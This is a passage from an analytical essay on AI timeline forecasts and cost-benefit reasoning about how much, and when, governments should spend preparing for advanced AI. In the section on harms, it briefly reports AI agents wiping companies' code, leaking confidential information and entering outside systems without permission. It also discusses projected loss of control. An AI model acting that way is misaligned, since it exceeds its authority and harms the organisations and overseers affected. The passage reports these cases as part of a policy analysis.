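But the four outcomes were not independent, because they all depended on how quickly language models and their training methods improved after 2022. If a single burst of progress could produce all four, the chance of seeing them together could be as high as the chance of the least likely one, 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. That still counts against the superforecasters, but people who forecast many technologies will sometimes see a 1-in-43 event.

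LEAP's misses probably share a cause too. Todd says that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue, and many of his forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued, so his forecasts for maths and coding were both too slow.

On this view, the long list of misses since 2021 comes from about two surprises: the rapid improvement of language models in 2022 and 2023, and the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. Both were in the same direction, but that would happen half the time even if forecasters were unbiased. A real bias is more likely because forecasters repeated the mistake after they had been warned about it. LEAP's experts gave their low coding forecast two months after the Forecasting Research Institute published the results of the Persuasion Tournament. Still, two surprises are too few to measure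 a bias precisely, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

### How far to move a forecast

Someone who wants to correct an AGI forecast for this bias has to estimate two things. One is *k*, how many times faster AI is improving on benchmarks than the forecaster assumed. The other is *s*, the share of the forecaster's expected wait that depends on that kind of progress, as opposed to obstacles that benchmarks don't capture. Then:

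corrected wait = original wait × (1 − *s* + *s* ÷ *k*)

LEAP's median expert expects AGI in 2050, if it arrives before 2100, which is a wait of 24 years from 2026. If benchmark progress is 1.5 times as fast as that expert assumed, the new date depends on how much of the wait is tied to benchmark progress. The date would move to 2047 if a third of the wait is, move to 2042 if all of it is, and stay at 2050 if none of it is. Nobody has measured that share, and it is the main thing Lifland and Erdil disagree about.

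The correction should be smaller for newer forecasts, because the forecasters may already have made part of it. LEAP's experts gave their AGI dates in April and May 2026, after GPT-5.2's coding result and after the best FrontierMath score had reached 40%. The researchers who answered AI Impacts' survey in December 2024 had seen neither, so the case for moving their dates is stronger.

The same caution applies to the chance of an early arrival. The superforecasters surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave a 12.6% chance of rapid progress by the end of 2030. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that the bias carries over to this forecast, and that the true chance is twice as high if it does. The corrected chance is then 18.9% (0.5 × 25.2% + 0.5 × 12.6%). A much larger correction, such as moving LEAP's median from 2050 to the early 2030s, would require evidence that AI is also doing better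 than expected at work that benchmarks don't measure.

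## How unequal costs turn a forecast into a decision

Suppose a government accepts the correction above and puts the chance of rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 at about 19%. It can't decide from that number alone whether to prepare. With a 19% chance of rain, most people would pack an umbrella but few would cancel an outdoor wedding, because the choice also depends on how bad each mistake would be. People who argue for early preparation think underpreparing would be so much worse than overpreparing that even a modest chance of rapid progress justifies preparing.

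### How strongly people state the argument

Sarma and colleagues present the case for and against the argument. If AI that transforms the economy arrives in the early 2030s and governments are unprepared, companies may release dangerous systems without safeguards, and regulation may be chaotic. If it doesn't arrive until 2050, a government that began in the 2020s will have paid early for testing facilities, skilled staff and monitoring, all of which it can use anyway.

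Sarma and colleagues apply the argument to security, but not to every kind of preparation. They think governments should plan security for the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being surprised by a dangerous capability would do much more harm than building testing facilities too early. They don't give a figure for either harm. They also note that the harm from underpreparing is vivid and easy to blame on someone, while the harm from overpreparing is often diffuse and delayed. This may explain why officials fear underpreparing more, but it doesn't show which mistake does more harm.

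Other official statements are more cautious than the slogan. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm. They don't say which cost is greater, and they don't recommend a policy.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) quotes the previous edition's version of the dilemma, in which early measures might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting might make it impossible to reduce the harm. Delay therefore looks worse than early action. A government can drop a measure that proves unnecessary, though this is hard once the measure is entrenched.

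The California Report on Frontier AI Policy argues that the cost of inaction now is extremely high if the people who warn of the most extreme risks are right, but says it is uncertain whether they are. It also argues that chances to act don't last. Engineers designed the early internet for a small, trusted community, and its security flaws persisted long after the network opened to everyone. In 1988, a student's program called the Morris worm infected 5% to 10% of all connected machines within a day.

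The internet example supports the premise that a government which waits for certainty will finish too late. But in all the main historical cases that Bommasani and colleagues chose, which also include tobacco and climate change, the warnings proved right. To know how far to trust early warnings, a government would also need to look at warnings that proved wrong.

In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, the philosopher Richard Chappell (2026) looks for the weakest premises that would still justify concern. He argues that superintelligence is a matter of time, that nobody can be confident it is more than a decade away, and that a reasonable person should allow at least a 1% chance of it within five years. He thinks we should urgently invest in research and precautions if there is even a 1% chance that within a decade we will build something humanity might not survive.

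In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Yoshua Bengio argues that, given the stakes, anyone who says there is nothing to worry about needs very strong evidence. He also extends the argument from preparing for AI to slowing it down, which he suggests may be worth doing to control the risks, even if it means finding a cure for cancer a bit later.

None of these writers estimates both how much preparation would cost and how much harm it would prevent, and a government needs both numbers to decide.

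### When preparation is worth its cost

Take a government that is deciding whether to pay for a set of preparations against one harmful event. Let *p* be the chance that the event happens, *L* the loss if the government is unprepared, *a* the share of that loss that preparation would avert, and *C* the cost of preparing. There are four possible results:

| | The event happens | The event doesn't happen |
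|---|---|---|
| The government prepares | *C* + (1 − *a*) × *L* | *C* |
| The government doesn't prepare | *L* | 0 |

Weighting each result by its probability gives an expected cost of *C* + *p* × (1 − *a*) × *L* with preparation and *p* × *L* without it. Preparation is therefore the cheaper choice when:

*p* × *a* × *L* > *C*

Dividing both sides by *a* × *L* gives the threshold, which is the lowest chance at which preparation pays for itself:

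threshold = *C* ÷ (*a* × *L*)

Suppose preparation costs 10 and the event would cause a loss of 1,000, measured in the same unit. If preparation averts the whole loss, it is worthwhile once the chance of the event exceeds 1%. If it averts only 10% of the loss, the threshold rises to 10%. If it averts 1%, the government would have to be certain of the event to break even.

Whether to prepare depends on the chance of the event and how well the preparation works, and the slogan that underpreparation costs more than overpreparation leaves out both. The slogan fits all of these examples equally well, because the loss is 100 times the cost of preparation in each. But someone who sees a 5% chance of the event should pay for preparation that averts the whole loss and refuse preparation that averts only 10% of it.

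Published forecasts can fall close to such a threshold. Superforecasters surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave a 12.6% chance of rapid progress by the end of 2030, just above 10%. But *p* is the chance of the loss, not of rapid progress. If rapid progress would cause the loss only half the time, *p* is 6.3%, and a preparation that averts 10% of the loss is no longer worth 10.

A preparation that is useful in other ways has a lower threshold. If the government gets back 4 of the 10 because its new experts also improve its ordinary work, the net cost is 6 and the threshold falls to 6%, so a probability of 6.3% is just high enough to justify the preparation. So it matters whether Sarma and colleagues are right that testing facilities and skilled staff would be valuable whenever AGI arrives.

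The rule also treats a loss of 1,000 as 100 times as bad as a loss of 10. Most people weigh ruin more heavily than that, which is why they insure their houses even though insurers take in more than they pay out. A government that is similarly averse to ruin could reasonably prepare at a somewhat lower chance than the rule requires.

### When to be ready

A government also has to choose a date by which to be ready. If it is ready early, it pays for staff and upkeep before it needs them, and if it is late, it suffers harm it could have prevented. The simplest assumption is that each year early causes a fixed loss, *E*, and each year late causes another fixed loss, *U*. The loss ratio is *U* ÷ *E*.

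Consider moving the target date back slightly. If AGI has already arrived by then, the delay adds costs at the rate *U*. If it hasn't, the delay saves money at the rate *E*. Let *F* be the chance that AGI arrives by the target date. Delay is worthwhile as long as:

(1 − *F*) × *E* > *F* × *U*

As the target moves later, *F* rises, until the two sides are equal and further delay no longer helps. At that point:

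*F* = *E* ÷ (*E* + *U*) = 1 ÷ (1 + loss ratio)

The government should aim to be ready at that quantile of its forecast. If being ready a year late is as bad as being ready a year early, the loss ratio is 1 and the target is the median. A ratio of 3 gives the 25% quantile, where further delay has a 75% chance of reducing the loss by 1 unit and a 25% chance of increasing it by 3, so the expected loss stays the same. A ratio of 9 gives the 10% quantile.

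Ana and Ben, the invented forecasters who share a median of 2045, should therefore make different plans. With a loss ratio of 9, Ana should aim to be ready by the end of 2028 and Ben by the end of 2035.

To apply the rule to LEAP's forecast, we first need to adjust its 25% date of 2039. That date is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert thought only 80% likely. The overall chance reaches 25% when the conditional chance reaches 31% (0.25 ÷ 0.8), which happens in about 2042 if the probability rises evenly between the published dates.

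A government that ignored the possibility of a very late arrival, or none, would aim for 2039, three years too soon. The error is larger at lower loss ratios. With a ratio of 1, the government would aim for 2050 instead of 2058.

The next table compares LEAP's experts with the AI safety leaders who met in February 2026. The two groups define AGI differently. LEAP's date for a 10% chance assumes that the probability rises evenly from zero at the end of 2026.

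| Loss ratio | Quantile | Be ready by, on LEAP experts' forecast | Be ready by, on safety leaders' forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2058 | 2033 |
| 3 | 25% | 2042 | 2030 |
| 9 | 10% | 2033 | Before 2030 |

The government subtracts the lead time to find out when to start. If a project takes five years and being late is three times as bad as being early (a loss ratio of 3), the government should start in 2037 on the LEAP experts' forecast, but should have started in 2025 on the safety leaders' forecast. Someone who accepts LEAP's dates can therefore agree with that ratio and still put the project off for a decade. Starting such a project at the end of 2026 would be justified on the LEAP forecast only with a loss ratio of about 12.

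The LEAP dates look more precise than they are, because they combine median answers to separate questions. A different person may have given the median answer each time, so the combined forecast may be one that nobody on the panel holds.

Medians also hide the forecasts of people who expect AGI soonest, which matter most when the loss ratio is high. Suppose three equally trustworthy experts put the chance of AGI by 2032 at 1%, 5% and 40%. The median is 5%, but a government that can't tell which expert is right should use the average, about 15%. With a loss ratio of 9, the government should be ready before 2032 if it uses the average, but not until after 2032 if it uses the median.

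Fixed yearly costs suit some preparations better than others. They are a fair approximation for income support, since each year without it leaves more displaced workers unprotected. They are a poor one for defences against an engineered pandemic, because a single release could do all the damage within months. If being late costs a lump sum, *K*, however short the delay, the government should be ready for any year in which:

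chance of arrival that year × *K* > *E*

If upkeep costs 1 a year and the avoidable loss is 50, the government should be ready as soon as the yearly chance reaches 2%. LEAP's figures imply an average of about 1.7% a year until 2039. If the chance is the same every year, an avoidable loss of 60 would justify being ready now, so even a fairly late forecast can support early preparation.

The date AGI arrives may also be the wrong deadline for preparing. AI could help someone design a pathogen long before any system meets LEAP's definition of AGI. A government preparing for engineered pandemics needs a forecast of when AI will have that ability, which would give it an earlier deadline.

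Both timing rules assume that the government picks its date now and sticks to it. In practice, it can also wait for better evidence before deciding.

### Why the first purchase doesn't justify the next

So far the government has been buying one fixed set of preparations. Real budgets can be larger or smaller, and the most useful measures usually come first. Suppose that the chance of a loss of 1,000 is 10%, so the expected loss is 100, and that each further 10 of spending achieves less than the last:

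| Total spending | Share of loss averted | Expected loss averted | Gain from the last 10 | Overall net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| 20 | 32% | 32 | 12 | 12 |
| 30 | 39% | 39 | 7 | 9 |
| 40 | 43% | 43 | 4 | 3 |
| 50 | 45% | 45 | 2 | −5 |

The best budget is 20, because the next 10 would avert an expected loss of only 7. But a budget of 40 still passes the earlier test, because it averts an expected loss of 43. An official who compares the whole programme with doing nothing could therefore approve twice the best amount and truthfully say that the benefits exceed the costs.

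In this example, the unequal costs of the two mistakes are a good reason to spend the first 10. To justify each further 10, the official has to show what it would achieve. If the chance of the event doubles to 20%, the best budget rises only from 20 to 30. A large change in the forecast can have a limited effect on spending because the later measures achieve little.

The value of more preparation also depends on how much already exists. *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* uses this kind of reasoning to argue against campaigning for more AI regulation. Barnett thinks society tends to regulate technologies too heavily and sees no strong reason to expect AI to be different. If so, such campaigns would push society further past the best level of regulation, even if some regulation is worthwhile.

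Barnett's argument depends on where society will end up without his help, and he calls his view of that a personal bias. The argument also doesn't carry over easily from regulation to preparation, because a country could have too many rules for AI developers and too few people who can test their models.

Someone could also accept Chappell's 1% and still deny that more safety research is worth funding. They might think that AI companies and governments already fund plenty of it, or that nobody can usefully study a technology that doesn't exist yet. Both objections are about *a*, the share of the loss that the extra money would avert, so a timeline forecast can't show whether they are right.

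### Whether the probabilities are good enough

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) object to using this kind of number in policy at all. They call this laundering speculation through "pseudo-quantification". An astronomer can use a known asteroid's orbit to calculate the chance that it will hit the Earth, and an insurer can count past car crashes, but nobody has a comparable method for estimating the chance that AI will destroy humanity.

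Narayanan and Kapoor make a strong case against treating these numbers as measurements. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament showed that we can't choose whose estimate of existential risk to use by looking for a good record on questions with known answers.

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that probabilities make forecasters accountable, because others can track who is consistently accurate about AI progress. She adds that probabilities complement scenario planning and qualitative predictions. Hickman was a product manager at Metaculus, whose business is collecting such forecasts. Her point about accountability works well for benchmark scores but badly for extinction, because no one would be left to check the forecasts if it happened.

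The government only needs to know whether the probability is above or below the threshold for acting, not its exact value. If the threshold is 1% and credible estimates run from 2% to 40%, all of them support acting. If the threshold is 10%, the same estimates fall on both sides of it, and the decision depends on which are right. Expensive or weakly effective measures have higher thresholds, so unreliable probabilities are a much bigger problem for them than for cheap and effective ones.

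A government that refuses to spend 10 to avert a loss of 100 acts as though the chance of that loss were below 10%, even if it never estimates the probability. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that governments still do better if they ignore numbers nobody can check, since anyone who wants funding can supply one. That worry about lobbying is reasonable, but it applies just as much to people who assure the government that the risk is negligible.

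Bengio trusts surveys of AI researchers about existential risk to some extent, much as he trusts economists' combined long-term predictions, but he thinks they aren't enough to base policy on by themselves. He relies more on the argument that superintelligence is plausible and could acquire dangerous goals in many ways, including from people who deliberately give it such goals.

In practice, the two sides agree more than they seem to. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would do more good than harm even if the risk from AI turned out to be negligible, which could include testing facilities and better defences against cyberattacks. They and people who are more worried about AI disagree mainly about burdensome restrictions, which only a substantial probability of disaster would justify.

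### Whether the argument would justify any amount of spending

Sarma and colleagues warn that the argument from unequal costs, taken to extremes, can justify almost any level of precautionary spending, because an advocate can always cite a possible catastrophe to defend one more safety measure.

The worry doesn't apply when the loss is limited and the government judges each purchase separately. In the budget example, the expected loss is 100, so preparation can't be worth more than that, and spending stops at 20 because later measures return too little.

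The limits largely disappear if the loss is human extinction. Suppose we value that loss at 1,000,000 and put its chance at 5%, which makes the expected loss 50,000. Spending another 10 is worthwhile if it averts just 0.02% of that expected loss. Nobody can measure an effect that small, so an advocate can claim it for almost any project without being proved wrong.

But high stakes also magnify the harm from a measure that backfires. If a project is equally likely to raise or lower the chance of extinction by the same amount, its expected benefit is zero no matter how bad extinction is. Narayanan and Kapoor think some restrictions on AI would probably increase existential risk. Advocates of a project therefore have to show that it is more likely to help than to hurt, and the size of the stakes is not evidence of that.

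An AI project that costs 10 should also be compared with the best other use of the money, such as preventing pandemics or nuclear war, which might kill enormous numbers of people too. If the AI project averts an expected loss of 50 and a pandemic project averts 80 for the same money, the pandemic project should come first, even though the AI project is worth five times its cost.

These replies imply a limit on the spending, but a government can't find that limit without estimates of the loss and of how well particular measures work.

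### Whether any speculative danger could use the same argument

Governments have to prioritise, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, and they don't worry much about alien invasions. An invasion would also be catastrophic, and a committee to prepare for one would be cheap. If the argument supports preparing for AGI but not for aliens, it must rely on something other than unequal costs.

Critics often compare the argument to Pascal's wager, in which even a tiny chance that God exists is supposed to justify belief because the reward is infinite. Bengio replies that the chance of an AI catastrophe isn't tiny. In a December 2023 survey, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction-level harm. He adds that we don't need to assume an infinite loss, since AI could cause many harms that are finite but still unacceptable.

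His reply works if the 5% estimate is informative, and AI researchers' skill at such forecasts is unproven. But even if the true probability were ten times lower, at 0.5%, it would still be far above the tiny probabilities that make Pascal's wager suspicious.

Pascal's mugging is a version of the problem without God. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises a huge reward in return. However little you believe him, he can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look worthwhile. In an online comment, Chappell says he is inclined to answer that the more someone promises, the less likely we should think they are to deliver. If the probability is inversely proportional to the stakes, so that *p* = *k* ÷ *L* for some small constant *k*, then *p* × *L* always equals *k* and the stranger gains nothing by raising his offer.

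Chappell doesn't apply this discount to existential risk, because he finds the huge stakes there much more credible. He says he has little to add for people who disagree. The case for treating AI differently therefore has to rest on evidence about AI.

His 1% chance within a decade shows why. We can't give even that small a chance to every catastrophe someone can describe. If 100 unrelated catastrophes each had a 1% chance per decade, the chance of at least one in a decade would be 63%. Humanity has gone many decades without one, so most catastrophes on such a list must be far less likely than 1%.

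The case for preparing for AI rests on more than the lack of proof that it is safe. Large companies are trying to build AGI, measured capabilities have been rising quickly, and even sceptical forecasters see a real chance of rapid progress. None of this shows that AGI would be catastrophic, but there is no similar evidence for an alien invasion.

The two dangers also differ in how much preparation could achieve. A government can test AI models for dangerous abilities and fix the weaknesses it finds in its own computer systems. But it has no idea what would help against aliens of unknown abilities and intentions, so *a* is close to zero. Bommasani and colleagues suggest also checking how much risk AI adds beyond that of older technologies such as search engines. If a model gives a would-be attacker only what a web search would, there is little extra loss to prevent.

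Some other dangers will also pass these tests, but that doesn't weaken the argument. Sarma and colleagues note that defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. If pandemics, nuclear war and AI all pass, a government should buy the cheapest and most effective preparations against each before buying expensive ones against any.

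## The cost of being unprepared and the spending it would justify

To apply the threshold rule, a government needs to know how much harm it would suffer if advanced AI arrived while it was unprepared, and how much of that harm preparation would prevent. Researchers have made serious attempts to estimate the harm, but they know far less about how much preparation would help. That uncertainty affects the spending they recommend more than any disagreement about the value of a life.

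### Harms already seen and harms still projected

People could misuse AI, AI systems could cause accidents, and their developers could lose control of them. Employers could also replace many workers quickly, and governments could make bad decisions in the resulting emergency. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports how 272 experts rated the probability and severity of 24 more narrowly defined risks.

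AI misuse and accidents already happen, so far on a limited scale. Criminals use fake photos and videos for extortion, and hackers use AI as an assistant. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Brian Jackson (2026) lists recently reported accidents in which AI agents wiped companies' code and leaked confidential information, and AI tools disrupted commercial platforms. He also cites a survey in which only one in five companies already using AI had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

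Jackson expects accidents like these to continue however careful companies are. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in systems with many interacting parts and little slack, because nobody can foresee how small failures will combine. Companies are now adding unpredictable agents to such systems, and the agents act faster than people can respond. A single accident might cost millions to billions of dollars. None of these accidents would be a national catastrophe, but enough of them could cancel out much of AI's economic benefit.

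Several times in 2026, AI agents got into outside organisations' computer systems without permission. These incidents show that agents can exceed their authority, but they are only weak evidence about whether people could stop a much more capable system that resisted them. Such a loss of control is still a projection. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a future emergency that could disrupt essential services and infrastructure.

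Mass unemployment caused by AI is also a projection. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues estimated that, if AI progress is rapid, there is about a 14% chance of a severe fall in the American workforce by 2050. Jackson adds that large job losses could provoke a violent backlash, as some earlier technological revolutions did.

Poor emergency decisions are the hardest part of the loss to measure, because people disagree about which decisions were poor. On 12 June 2026, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models that the company had already released. People might disagree about whether that was a sensible precaution or a panic. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, worry that disruption from AI will lead to a political backlash and then to badly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centres.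 A government that has decided in advance when it would restrict a model has less need to improvise, although its plan could also be bad.

### Expert estimates of severe harm

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, one group of researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5% and their mean was about 16%. Another group estimated the probability that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. Their median was 10% and their mean was about 19%.

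Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the second group's answers should have been lower, if anything. The wording again changed the answers, this time by making one route to disaster more vivid. The choice between the median and the mean matters even more. A minority of respondents gave very high probabilities, which raise the mean to two or three times the median. The mean is the right figure for calculating an expected loss, but it depends heavily on a few people's answers.

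Neither question included a time frame, so a budget office can't tell how much of the 5% or 10% applies to the next decade. The answers also don't show how much of the risk comes from fast progress, which a government needs to know if it is worried about being unprepared when AI arrives.

The Forecasting Research Institute came closer to measuring this in LEAP's ninth wave, in May and June 2026. It asked panellists for separate forecasts under slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030, and defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert's forecasts were:

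| Outcome | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

The experts expect rapid progress to add four percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 and $24 billion to one year's cybercrime losses. Even if progress is slow, they expect annual cybercrime losses to more than double from the nearly $21 billion that Americans reported in 2025.

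Panellists who expected more harm from rapid progress, and many who expected less, agreed that speed leaves society less time to adapt, which supports the argument for preparing early. But the gap between the two columns doesn't measure how much harm preparation would prevent. Some of the extra harm would happen however well a government prepared, and panellists presumably assumed that governments would prepare to some extent.

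Rapid progress may not account for the whole gap. The median expert expected $31 billion of cybercrime losses in 2026 if progress was rapid by 2030, and $25 billion if it was slow. The year was almost half over when the panel answered, and AI progress in 2029 can't cause fraud in 2026. Panellists may have assumed that in a rapid-progress world AI was already advancing faster in 2026, or that such a world was more dangerous in other ways.

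Forecasters think smaller disasters are much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster said 70%, and the public said 35%. Assuming such an event happens by 2050, experts and superforecasters gave even odds that it would come by 2035, which puts the experts' overall chance by 2035 at about 31%. They most often expected it to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. The threshold of 50 deaths is low, since a single plane crash can kill more people.

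If progress is rapid, the median expert sees about a 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. Without that assumption, the median expert expects the number of authoritarian states in the top ten to stay about the same. The estimates of worthwhile spending below count deaths but not political harm, which has no obvious price.

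### From a 1% risk to a share of GDP

US government agencies value a life at around $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. They base such figures mostly on wages. If workers accept $1,000 less pay for a job where the chance of death is lower by 1 in 10,000, then 10,000 of them together give up $10 million to prevent one expected death.

In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) applies this value to AI. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of US GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger falls within the next 20 years, the $100,000 comes to $5,000 a year, or about 6% of GDP. The risk to people already alive is enough to justify this figure, without counting future generations.

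For comparison, he notes that the United States lost nearly 4% of GDP in a pandemic with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. He concedes that few people think this loss was the ideal amount to spend on Covid-19.

The $100,000 is what it would be worth to remove the entire risk. The right budget also depends on how much risk the money removes. Jones derives this rule, where *s* is the share of GDP to spend:

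*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, so $10 million is about 180 years of the average American's consumption. If effectiveness is 0.01 and the risk is 1%, the right side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%.

The full model replaces the fixed effectiveness with diminishing returns. Let *h* be the share of the removable risk that one full year of GDP would eliminate, and *G* the total spending in years of GDP. Then:

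remaining risk = unremovable risk + removable risk × (1 − *h*)^*G*

Jones starts with a 1% risk of extinction over ten years. He assumes that spending could remove at most half of that risk, and that *h* is 50%. Under these assumptions, his model gives an optimal budget of 15.8% of GDP a year for the decade. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Optimal share of GDP a year |
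|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Value of life is $5 million | 8.3% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 0.1% | 0 |
| Danger comes after 5 years | 16.9% |
| Danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| Future people count too, in numbers equal to today's population | 29.5% |
| Money can remove only a tenth of the risk | 0 |
| A year of GDP removes only 10% of the removable risk | 0 |

Halving the value of life cuts the optimal budget roughly in half, while dividing *h* by five reduces it to zero. The optimal budget is still above 5% of GDP when *h* is 20%, but it is zero when *h* is 10%.

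### A problem with the model's figures

The supposedly optimal baseline budget costs about four times what its benefit is worth. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs each person about $134,000. With *h* at 50%, this would reduce the removable risk from 0.5% to 0.17%, lowering each person's risk of death by 0.33 percentage points. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $33,000.

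The cause appears to be a mismatch of units in the January 2025 draft. Jones measures spending against income over the whole ten-year period, but he measures the value of a life in single years of consumption. This overstates the value of a life tenfold relative to the cost of saving it.

Valuing lives at a tenth as much has the same effect on the model's result as making the risk a tenth as large, so the table already contains some of the corrected results. After this correction, a 1% risk would justify no spending under the baseline assumptions, because the table's budget for a 0.1% risk is zero. A 5% risk would justify spending 8.3% of GDP a year, and a 10% risk would justify 15.8%.

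After the correction, there is still a case for spending, but it depends much more on the size of the risk. The median of 5% in the AI Impacts survey would support an enormous budget if researchers meant the next ten years. If they meant the next century, the risk in the coming decade could easily be too small to justify any spending at this level of effectiveness.

Jones also ran the model ten million times with randomly chosen assumptions, including risks from 0% to 2%. The optimal budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. Allowing risks up to 10% raised the average to 20.7%. The mismatch of units would inflate these averages too, and correcting it would make the optimal budget zero in more runs.

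The share of runs with no spending depends on the values assumed for *h*, so even with the units corrected, it would not be the probability that spending is a mistake. Jones treated every value between 0% and 99% as equally likely and had no data for choosing that range. Someone who doubts that money can do much about AI risk would choose lower values and get zero spending in far more runs.

In the chapter he published later in 2025, Jones again concluded that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most of the cases he considered. Stanford GSB (2026) puts this at more than $310 billion a year and quotes him as saying, "I can't tell you exactly what the right number is". He is sure only that it is far above current spending. Platypus Economics' *How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?* notes that he has since taken leave from Stanford to work at Anthropic. His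 model takes the development of AI as given, and he considers separately how much risk people should accept in return for faster growth.

### How much risk a dollar removes

No one has measured *h* or anything like it. Researchers can test whether a safeguard stops a model from answering dangerous questions, but they can't observe how much it reduces the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened.

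Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) say in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* that the effectiveness of legal and policy measures against such harms remains uncertain. To find the most promising measures, they asked 24 American specialists in AI technology and policy. That may be the best method available, but it produces informed opinion, from which a finance ministry can't work out what another billion dollars would achieve.

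An overall figure for effectiveness also doesn't show how soon useful projects might run out as spending grows. If they run out quickly, a government could be justified in spending billions but not hundreds of billions, even if the risk is high.

### A package that also covers pandemics and nuclear war

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, start with a list of measures and ask whether the US government should fund them. They use the same kind of cost-benefit test that agencies apply to transport and environmental rules. Like Jones, they want a case that doesn't depend on benefits to future generations, since most voters wouldn't accept heavy sacrifices for people who may never exist.

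The risk estimates come mainly from the philosopher Toby Ord. He estimated that over the next century there is a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, a 3% chance of one from engineered pandemics, and a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war. The chance of at least one of these is about 17%, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. Since some people would survive, each American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade by these estimates, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

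Shulman and Thornley estimate that their measures would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. The benefit to Americans follows in four steps:

1. With a world population below 9 billion, each American's risk of death falls by at least five-ninths of 0.1 points, or about 0.055 points.
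2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million each, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the whole benefit comes after ten years, discounting it at 7% a year reduces it to $646 billion.

The benefit exceeds the cost by more than half, even though the calculation assumes a low value of life and a high discount rate. Using the department's main value of life, $11.8 million, would multiply the benefit by 1.7, and using a 3% discount rate would multiply it by about 1.5.

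The assumed fall in risk matters much more. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate than 0.1, which would make the benefit five times as large. But if the measures lowered the risk by only 0.05 points, the benefit would be $323 billion and the package would fail the test. To defend 0.1, they ask readers to imagine many worlds that fit what we know about ours, and they find it plausible that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every 1,000. They offer no measurement to support this, so a reader with different intuitions has no way to check the figure.

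Jones also disagrees greatly with Shulman and Thornley about how much spending reduces risk. In Jones's baseline, spending 1% of GDP a year for a decade, about $3.1 trillion, lowers the risk by 0.03 points. Shulman and Thornley expect at least three times that reduction for about an eighth of the money, so each dollar removes more than 20 times as much risk as in Jones's baseline. Some of the difference is reasonable, because Shulman and Thornley chose cheap, specific measures and cover three dangers instead of one. But a gap that large shows how little anyone knows about how effective such spending would be.

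Their package also includes little spending on AI. Of the roughly $320 billion in costs they itemise, up to $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. Almost all the rest is for pandemics, including a $122 billion network to monitor waterways and wastewater for new pathogens.

Shulman and Thornley argue that the pandemic measures would pay for themselves even if they only prevented pandemics like Covid-19. One estimate puts the American cost of that pandemic at $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of another by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures cost. The benefits of the whole package could therefore exceed its cost even if the AI spending achieved nothing. This argument strongly supports spending on pandemic defences, which would also help against pathogens designed with AI, but it gives much less support to AI safety research.

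### Whether the money would save more lives elsewhere

A project can pass a cost-benefit test without being the best use of the money. Shulman and Thornley's package would cost about $2.2 million per American life saved, before discounting. That is cheap by the standards of US agencies, which approve safety rules that cost several times as much per life.

Some health budgets use lower values. At $100,000 for each year of healthy life, Shulman and Thornley put the benefit at $412 billion, just above the cost. At the older American benchmark of $50,000, the benefit would be half that, which is less than the cost of the whole package. They reply that the $50,000 benchmark has no principled basis and that no one has updated it for inflation since the mid-1990s. If the measures lower the risk by 0.5 percentage points, the benefit exceeds the cost at either value.

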